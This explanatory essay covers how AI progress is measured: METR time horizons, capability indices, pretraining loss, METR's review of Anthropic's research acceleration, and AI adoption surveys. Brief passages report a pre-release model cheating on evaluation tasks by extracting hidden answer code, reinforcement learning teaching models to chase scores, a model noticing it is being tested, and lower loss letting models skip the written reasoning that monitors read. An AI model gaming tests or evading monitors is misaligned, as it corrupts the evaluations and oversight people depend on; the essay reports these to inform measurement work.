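METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the old series, so only those were measured on both sets of tasks. Companies had withdrawn some of the others, so METR couldn't run them again. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR skipped others because they were too far behind the leading models to affect the trend.

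These are some of the 50 percent horizons, in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

No single offset could join the old and new series, because the new estimates were lower for early models and higher for recent ones. This made the trend steeper, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days. Growth over a year is 2^(365 ÷ doubling time in days), so estimated growth rose from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. Over three years, the old rate gives roughly 100-fold growth and the new rate 330-fold.

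The new doubling time is just inside the old 95 percent range of 129 to 211 days. METR warned against being too reassured by this. The range shows how far the result might move with an entirely new set of tasks, but the two suites share most of their tasks.

METR separated the effect of the software from that of the tasks by running three models on the new tasks with both software systems. The horizons were nearly the same: 6 and 5 minutes for GPT-4o, 56 and 57 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 116 and 119 for o3. Most of the change therefore came from the tasks and from random variation between runs. METR had no rigid rule for selecting tasks, and it accepted "this slight change in the quantity being estimated" to get a better suite.

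METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. METR calculated the new figure by combining new estimates for later models with its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Those three early points strongly affect the slope, so the unchanged doubling time is less reassuring than it looks.

A fixed set of reference models would make the next splice easier. Anyone can keep running a model whose developer has published its weights, much as a laboratory keeps a cylinder of reference gas. But they also have to preserve the software around the model. METR left out GPT-2 because of that software, even though the model's weights are public.

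In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and had less effect on earlier ones.

### The new tasks of November 2026

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said the enlarged suite was already nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A time horizon has no upper limit in theory, but METR can't measure one much longer than the longest tasks in the suite.

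On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which reports results from a third suite that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

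The difference between 3.6 months, or about 110 days, and January's 131 days is not enough alone to show that progress has sped up, because the tasks and the period both affect the figure. METR's January suite had already given 89 days for models released since 2024.

Models did worse at work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of such work. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

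Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. AI companies train models heavily on problems with answers that a computer can check, which would help to explain such a gap. A series made only of checkable tasks could therefore exaggerate overall progress. Adding tasks that require judgment would correct this, but people have to mark them, and their standards may drift over the years. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

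### Why the trend is sturdier than the level

METR first put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the original study's main authors wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. With the January tasks, the range narrowed to about 3 to 12 hours.

The human completion times are a weak point. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human time for 29 percent of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Of the 31 longest tasks, METR had timed people on only five. METR estimates that 80 percent of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. With errors this large, the tasks listed as longest probably rank there partly because someone overestimated their length, which makes the longest horizons too high. METR's rough correction would lower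 them by 30 percent, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60 percent.

The horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, though it failed a few very short tasks. When METR changed those failures to passes, the curve became steeper, which lowered the horizon to 9 hours. Leaving out the tasks published online cut the original 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done unusually well. Anthropic, which makes the model, told METR that it had not trained on them.

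*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis from the end of November, tested how uncertainty in the human completion times affects the results. Counting people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version.

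Multiplying every human time by the same factor doesn't change the trend, just as two laboratories can disagree about the level of carbon dioxide and agree about its rise. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon doubles too, and the ratio between any two horizons stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task doesn't cancel. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, and doing so would distort the trend. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised a similar worry about the long tasks, because a consistent error in estimating their length could make progress in 2025 look faster or slower than it was.

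METR replies to critics of its precision that the slope of the long-run trend was always the main result. This defends the chart well but does little to justify quoting a single model's horizon to the minute. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the 80 percent horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. Even an error that large would shift a forecast by only about 12 months, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings at 3.6 months each.

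### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

METR's chart usually has a logarithmic axis, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks as large as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the two steps are equally hard for an AI model. They reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks, using a flexible curve instead of a straight line to relate a task's difficulty to the time it takes a human.

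The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks in that range were about equally difficult for AI models. The step from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the next tenfold increase. The method also predicted success better on tasks it had not seen, by all 12 measures. These results cast doubt on the idea that each doubling is the same amount of progress, but not on the exponential growth in horizons itself. The relationship may not stay roughly straight for longer tasks, where there could be another flat or steep stretch.

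In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis argues that AI capability has no interval scale, on which each unit represents the same amount, as each degree Celsius does for temperature. Benchmark results can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. If he is right, we can't tell from the data whether AI is accelerating or slowing down.

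Epoch AI does treat the ECI as an interval scale, saying that a gain from 100 to 110 should, in theory, be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But the equal spacing depends on assuming that scores follow a logistic curve. Someone could stretch the upper half of the scale, bend the curves to match, and predict exactly the same scores. Lewis's argument is therefore stronger, because the scores can't show which version of the scale is right.

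Time horizons partly avoid the problem because they are measured in hours of human work, which are a real unit. It makes sense to claim that models can do tasks seven times as long as they could a year ago, but not that they are seven times as capable. Many practical uses require only knowing which models are more capable. For example, a government could require extra safeguards for any model that outperforms a named reference model, even if it doesn't know by how much.

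A single scale also hides differences between skills. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* splits capability into four kinds, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models. METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software tasks.

### Task lengths inside the companies

In 2026 OpenAI and Google began to publish how well their models do on work their own employees assign. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared these in-house horizons with METR's scale. METR hadn't measured the same models, so Naam converted the models' ECI scores into estimated METR horizons. At 80 percent success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the conversion gave 26.7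 hours, compared with about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google.

The exact ratios deserve little weight because they combine the errors of two scales and of the conversion between them. An 80 percent horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no model could do. If a fifth of employees' requests are impossible or too vague, even a perfect model succeeds only 80 percent of the time, whatever the task's length. METR has made the same point about 99 percent horizons, which would drop to zero if 2 percent of the tasks were broken.

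Still, a gap this large probably isn't an artefact. OpenAI reported that its own models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original suite. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, including the two at the top of the ECI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

METR had warned of such a gap. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and it measures how long they take people who are new to them. Someone who already knows the project would often need much less time. METR therefore compares a two-hour task with two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer.

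A constant gap between the test and the workplace would not change the trend. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap widened between June and October, because OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts. Four months is a short time to judge this, and employees may have given the models harder work as the models improved. Longer in-house series with a stable sample of tasks could settle the question, but only the companies can produce them.

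### How the chart became famous, and how people misread it

METR's chart of AI progress has spread unusually far and fast for a technical chart. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) describes the tech world as eagerly awaiting each update. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, though critical, quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called METR's benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". The *New York Times* compared the trend to Moore's law, the repeated doubling over decades of the number of components on a computer chip.

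Jacob Steinhardt, who writes about AI safety, compared METR's chart to the Keeling curve and suggested it could guide strategy on AI risk as Keeling's record did on climate. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the chart helped inspire calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. They add that Keeling's curve shows a physical quantity, while each point on METR's chart is a statistical estimate that someone can improve.

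Much of the chart's success comes from its unit, since anyone can picture a task that takes an hour. But the unit is also easy to misread. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, and a model that succeeds at them is typically several times faster. Many people wrongly think it means that the model can work on its own for two hours.

The 50 percent success rate is just as easy to misunderstand. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning the model on a task it had failed would therefore often not help.

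A model with an eight-hour time horizon cannot necessarily take over an eight-hour working day, because most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score. Some work is worth handing to AI only if the AI succeeds more than 98 percent of the time. METR says it would need about 300 varied tasks in each range of task lengths to measure a horizon at 99 percent reliability.

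News reports also give different doubling times for the same chart. In February 2026, Coast FM reported a doubling every seven months, while Newsroom America attributed a doubling every four months to the original chart. The first figure is METR's trend since 2019, and the second is closer to its trend for recent years. A publisher could prevent confusion by printing the period each rate covers beside it.

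### The two measures as long-run series

Time horizons and the ECI are less directly linked to harm than carbon dioxide levels are. Scientists can use physics to estimate warming from the concentration of carbon dioxide, but nobody has a comparable way to convert hours or ECI points into damage. Time horizons are linked to harm somewhat more directly than the ECI is, because long software and research tasks bear on whether AI could speed up its own development. The ECI combines many skills, so a high score doesn't show which dangerous things a model can do.

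The trend is so steep that METR's wide error bars are less of a problem than they appear. Historically, its 95 percent range has extended about a factor of two either way, which makes the typical error about half a doubling. At a doubling every 131 days, the trend grows by that much in about two months. The carbon dioxide trend at Mauna Loa took about five months to grow by its typical measurement error. This rough comparison leaves out errors that change with task length or with each new task suite.

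Both series are weakest on comparability. METR changed its tasks twice in 2026 and corrected its formula once. The ECI handles new tests better because every recalculation uses all the models that link them, but its past values change. Anyone drafting a law or agreement that refers to either series should name the version and keep a copy of the data.

Both measures can also be manipulated. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks in METR's older data took between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that their topics were public. A company could raise its result by training on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to. The ECI is harder to manipulate this way because it combines 41 benchmarks, but it relies partly on scores that developers choose to publish. Epoch AI adds its own tests and independent results to limit the bias.

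Models can also distort the measurement by cheating. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the summary before METR could publish it.

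## Indicators that only AI companies can supply

METR and Epoch AI can test any AI model a company has released, but by then the company may have had a better one for months. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article about charts Anthropic published on 4 December, reports that an internal model from August already predicted text about as well as Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company had released by December. On the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and the company's best internal model scored 186.3.

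Stanford HAI, a university institute that tracks the AI industry, notes that frontier companies have stopped reporting how many adjustable numbers their models contain, but that outsiders can still estimate the computing power used in training. These estimates can be far from accurate. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December that people often overestimate the computing power behind Claude models.

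Outsiders have even less information about how well a model predicted text before its later training, how much of AI research is done by AI, how closely anyone oversees AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps), and how a company divides its computing power.

### Anthropic's three measurements

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed ways of measuring the last three and published a snapshot of its own numbers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes them in this way:

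- **AI-led research:** the extent to which AI, as opposed to people, is building the next version of itself.
- **Oversight of agents:** the company's ability to oversee and intervene in what AI agents do on its systems.
- **Compute allocation:** how the company divides the computing resources that power the development of more capable models.

Two companies could follow these descriptions and still count differently. If a company's agents write 90 percent of its code, run 60 percent of its experiments and choose 10 percent of its research questions, the company could report any of the three figures as "the share of research done by AI". The code figure is also close to its maximum, so it would soon stop showing change. Related indicators, such as how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget is spent on computing instead of staff, can change more before they reach a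 limit.

The share of agent actions that staff review depends on the number of actions as well as the effort spent checking them. If staff review 1,000 actions a day while the total grows from 10,000 to 100,000, the reviewed share drops from 10 to 1 percent, even if staff work just as carefully. An unweighted share also counts reading a file the same as deleting a database. Percentages can also hide growth in computing power. A company that cuts research from 50 to 40 percent of its computing power while doubling the total has increased research computing by 60 percent.

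Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* used previously unreported internal data to show that AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic chose what to disclose, and it expects its numbers to shift if companies agree to slow down. One snapshot can't show a trend, but it provides a baseline if the company repeats the measurement in the same way.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

Pretraining loss has a much more exact definition. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. Researchers then test it on text it has not seen:

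loss = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose p is 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 for the four tokens in a passage. The values of −ln(p) are 0.11, 0.69, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average, 0.95, is the loss. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, which is why loss is also called log-perplexity. In this example, perplexity is e^0.95, or about 2.6, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.6 equally likely tokens.

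On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this number as a shared yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that most other techniques harness it. He published OpenAI's own values even though they show competitors where the company stands. These are some of them, from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 机器之心, with perplexity calculated on the assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms:

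| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.1 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.1 |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the full curve of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a four- to tenfold acceleration.

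Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the new rate, compared with almost a year and a half at the old one. These estimates are rough because the fit uses release dates and leaves out the internal model.

Pachocki's case for loss rests largely on the weaknesses of benchmarks. Loss is a single number that covers a broad range of abilities, and it doesn't saturate as quickly as a benchmark does. It could be a warning sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Developers can also measure it before the next stage of training, which may be riskier. He suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

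Others at METR welcomed the data. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes one staff member arguing that loss is a much better basis for pacing than computing power, because companies are learning to get more from the same amount of computing. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, however, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Setting a limit at 0.70 would require some evidence of what a model can do at that level, and so far people have been able to get that evidence only after somebody has built such a model.

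### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing his company's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set a limit.

It misses the effects of reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model attempts tasks and the computer strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Much of what makes a model good at code and science comes from this stage. These are the cases 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's charts:

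| Model | Pretraining loss, on its maker's scale | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's models gained 22 points while their loss barely changed. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

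His next objection is that companies could easily make their loss look worse to stay within a limit. They could change how the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the model, falls at the end of pretraining. They could also add a second training goal, or let the format of the test text drift from what the model is used to. None of these changes need weaken the finished product, and customers don't choose a model by its loss, so the company would give up almost nothing. To look weaker on an index like the ECI, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about its scores. Cigarette makers had a similar opportunity with ventilated filters.

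Kaplan's most debatable argument is that a limit on pretraining could make AI less safe. Companies might put smaller pretrained models through much heavier reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. He gives misalignment scores, where lower is better, from an automated audit of four models that went through later training together. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67.

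Four models from one company are weak evidence, as Kaplan concedes, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. Lower loss could also make models harder to monitor. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which is one of the things monitors read. Kaplan replies that better pretraining also improves the monitors, but nobody has shown which effect is larger.

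Kaplan's objections to loss as an indicator matter less if the aim is to keep a record. Carbon dioxide concentration is worth recording even though it doesn't measure storm damage. A company also has little reason to distort its loss figures until a rule depends on them, which is a good reason to begin the series before anyone sets a limit. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track it alongside capability after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how far people remain involved.

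### Why the two curves have different heights

In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of different companies' loss curves are comparable, because each company uses its own data and units. OpenAI's latest public model has a loss of 0.761 and Anthropic's has 0.237, but this doesn't mean that Anthropic's model predicts text three times as well.

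The choice of text matters because some text is easier to predict. Computer code, for example, is more repetitive than a novel. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Keeping the sample private makes it less likely to appear in training data, but a company's code is not typical of everything people write. If AI models wrote some of the sample, later models might also predict it unusually well.

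The unit used to report loss matters because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 250 on a 1,000-character passage. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens, its loss per token is 1.0. If the other splits it into 200, its loss per token is 1.25. Both have a loss of 0.25 per character.

The same problem may have distorted OpenAI's curve. thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were longer, an uncorrected curve would miss some real progress in 2024, making the earlier trend look too flat and the later change too sharp. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the curve's shape could be an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

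The shape of a curve depends on which models it includes. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or about 0.027 a year. From Mythos Preview in April 2026 to Opus 5.5 in September, it fell from 0.250 to 0.243, a slower rate of about 0.017 a year. If the period ends instead with the internal model from September, at 0.231, the rate is 0.046 a year, an acceleration that a chart ending with Opus 5.5 would not show.

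To compare loss levels, companies would need a common test text held by a third party. The holder would have to keep the text offline and unpublished so that it stays out of training data. It should include code and several languages and subjects. Companies would need to report loss per character or per byte, and to give their models the same amount of preceding text, because more context makes prediction easier. The test would also have to run on the model as it was before reinforcement learning, a version that companies rarely release. The holder would need to either get access to that version or watch the company's staff run the test on a sealed machine.

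The sample also has to be large enough. If the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5, the average over 10,000 independent tokens has a random error of 0.015, half the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's internal model. A million tokens would reduce the error to 0.0015. Testing both models on the same text cancels some of this error, but neighbouring tokens are not independent, which adds some back.

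No text stays fresh for decades, because a passage written in 2026 will be easier for a later model trained on accounts of the same events. The holder would therefore have to introduce new text every few years and run the same models on both old and new text. A few models with public weights could serve as the reference if someone preserves the versions from before reinforcement learning.

### Different breaks in loss and capability

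If OpenAI's pretraining began to improve several times faster in early 2026, one might have expected test scores to start rising faster at about the same time. But neither the ECI nor METR's capability index has a matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation that METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed in a research note dated 5 December.

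Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time. On most capability tests, a model can write many tokens before it answers, which lets it work through the problem and correct mistakes. Models differ in how well they use those extra tokens, and the three researchers think the balance between this skill and raw prediction has varied over time in OpenAI's models. On this view, the gain from GPT-4o to o3 would have come mostly from better use of extra tokens, with loss almost flat. If better prediction accounted for more of the gains in 2026, the loss curve could bend sharply while overall capability improved at a steadier pace.

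This explanation fits the pattern in Kaplan's table, but it is a hypothesis from a METR note, and METR reviews its notes less than its reports. Researchers could test it by giving models of different ages the same tasks and a fixed number of tokens to write. If the explanation is right, scores with very few tokens should follow loss more closely than the usual scores do.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

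Before these curves came out, METR had tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up research inside one company, Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

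The assessment, published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Its main evidence was the AECI:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8) |
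| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR said the figure in the last row may be lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, a company moving at twice its old speed would move at 1.2 times the old speed without the AI. METR thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

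Readers could check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the redactions removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a reasonable worry if one thinks AI is already moving too fast. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so releasing it might not have settled the argument.

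Readers soon redrew the published chart of AECI scores. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) made versions with no trend lines, with only public models, and with only the largest model family available at each time. In dprkay's view, the data fit a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, combined with a slope about 1.6 times the earlier one. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against a jump combined with a steeper slope.

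In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist accepts the acceleration but questions its cause. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary ECI began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-time benefit from reinforcement learning a year later, and AI assistance played a smaller part than METR thought. The public scores can't rule this out. More years of data would help, because after a one-time improvement in method the scores should rise at a steady new rate, whereas AI that keeps getting better at research should make them accelerate again.

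METR's access also exposed a difference between what Anthropic published and what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

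An earlier review by METR (2026) found a simpler mistake in Anthropic's February report, which had counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarising a staff survey on AI use. Outside readers could not have found the miscount from the summary. METR thought the survey was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about risk, but it accepted the report's conclusion because of other evidence.

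### What the law requires

As of early December 2026, the AI laws of California, New York and the European Union do not require companies to publish pretraining loss, the share of research done by AI, the share of agent actions that anyone oversees, or how they divide their computing power.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to regular reporting from inside a company. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send that office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The law doesn't require any particular measurement in these summaries, and it exempts them from public records requests.

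New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, starting on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record test results and the computing power and energy used in training, and to give these records to the EU's AI Office on request. Developers must also notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which the law presumes to carry systemic risk. The Commission can therefore obtain some of the numbers a series would need, but it does not routinely receive the four discussed here, and the public does not automatically see the numbers it obtains.

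Both American laws define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. According to McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier, and many used far less. A company may still have duties because of another, larger model. But a threshold based on computing power becomes a worse indicator of capability as training methods improve. Since June, Anthropic has been asking for a large-developer threshold of 10^25.

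### From single disclosures to a series

The simplest improvement would be for companies to report on a fixed date every quarter, including on models they had not released. They couldn't then wait for a flattering moment, and outsiders would notice a missing report. Companies would also have to keep their old pretrained models and the test software so that they could recalculate the early values when the test text changed.

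Someone outside the company has to check the numbers. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to its own staff's. An evaluator who stays for years could apply the same definitions each time and notice when the company changes its method. METR produced a good estimate for one autumn in eleven weeks, but the same team would have to come back with the same access to produce the next point in the series.

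Companies will probably keep redacting these data as long as they help competitors. They could instead publish an index, with the first measurement set at 100, to show the trend without revealing the level. thezvi similarly says that, for loss, the path within one family of models matters more at first than comparisons between companies. If the trend itself is secret, the evaluator could hold the full figures and publish them after a fixed delay, perhaps a year, when they would be less useful to a rival. Regulators would need to see them immediately, since a year-old warning would be of little use at the pace OpenAI's loss curve shows.

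## Measuring the spread of AI and how much people delegate to it

Most people who use AI don't work for the companies that build it, so statistical offices can ask them about it directly. The offices can use the answers to track gradual changes in diffusion (the spread of AI use among people, firms and tasks) and delegation (handing work or decisions to AI with little or no human review of each step).

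News reports about "AI adoption" often mix up four quantities: how many people have access to AI, how many use it at all, how much of their work they do with it, and how much work AI does without human review. In an invented town with 100 firms and 1,000 workers, five firms have 124 workers each and the other 95 have four each. Four of the large firms and 14 of the small ones use AI. In those firms, 400 people each use it for four hours of a 40-hour week, and a quarter of that work goes unchecked.

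| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 18 of 100 | 18% |
| Workers at those firms | 552 of 1,000 | 55% |
| Workers who use AI themselves | 400 of 1,000 | 40% |
| Working hours that involve AI | 1,600 of 40,000 | 4% |
| Working hours of AI use that nobody reviews | 400 of 40,000 | 1% |

Someone selling AI could truthfully quote 55 percent, and a sceptic could truthfully quote 1 percent. If every user doubled their hours with AI, only the last two figures would change.

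### What the surveys ask

Real figures differ just as widely. These are the main American and European surveys:

| Survey | Who answers | What it covers | Frequency | Recent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), US Census Bureau | About 20,000 of the 200,000 businesses contacted each time | AI use in any business function in the last two weeks | Every two weeks | 24.6% of firms, September to October 2026 |
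| Eurostat's enterprise survey | Firms with ten or more employees, in 32 countries | Use of any of eight listed AI technologies | Yearly since 2023 | 20.0% of EU firms, 2025 |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individual Americans | Use of generative AI, such as ChatGPT, at work | Quarterly | 41% of workers, November 2025 |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, Atlanta Fed | Senior executives of US firms | Use of AI by the firm | AI questions in November 2025 | 78% of workers are at firms that use AI |

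Eurostat has the longest of these series. The share of EU firms using AI was 7.7 percent in 2021, 8.1 percent in 2023, 13.5 percent in 2024 and 20 percent in 2025 (The Sofia Globe, *Eurostat*, 2025).

At the end of 2025, the Census Bureau's figure for AI adoption in the United States was 18 percent, while the executives' figure was 78 percent. In a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) attributes much of the gap to firm size. The Census figure counts every firm equally, but the executives' figure weights firms by number of employees. About 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9 percent with at least 250 employ 56 percent of all workers and use AI the most.

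According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weighting the bureau's survey answers by employment raises the figure from 18 percent to only 32 percent, which accounts for 14 points of the 60-point gap. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in the questions and in who answers them. Allen suggests that businesses may take the Census question to mean substantial use, and that executives may feel pressure to say that their firms use AI. About a tenth of the Census respondents say they don't know.

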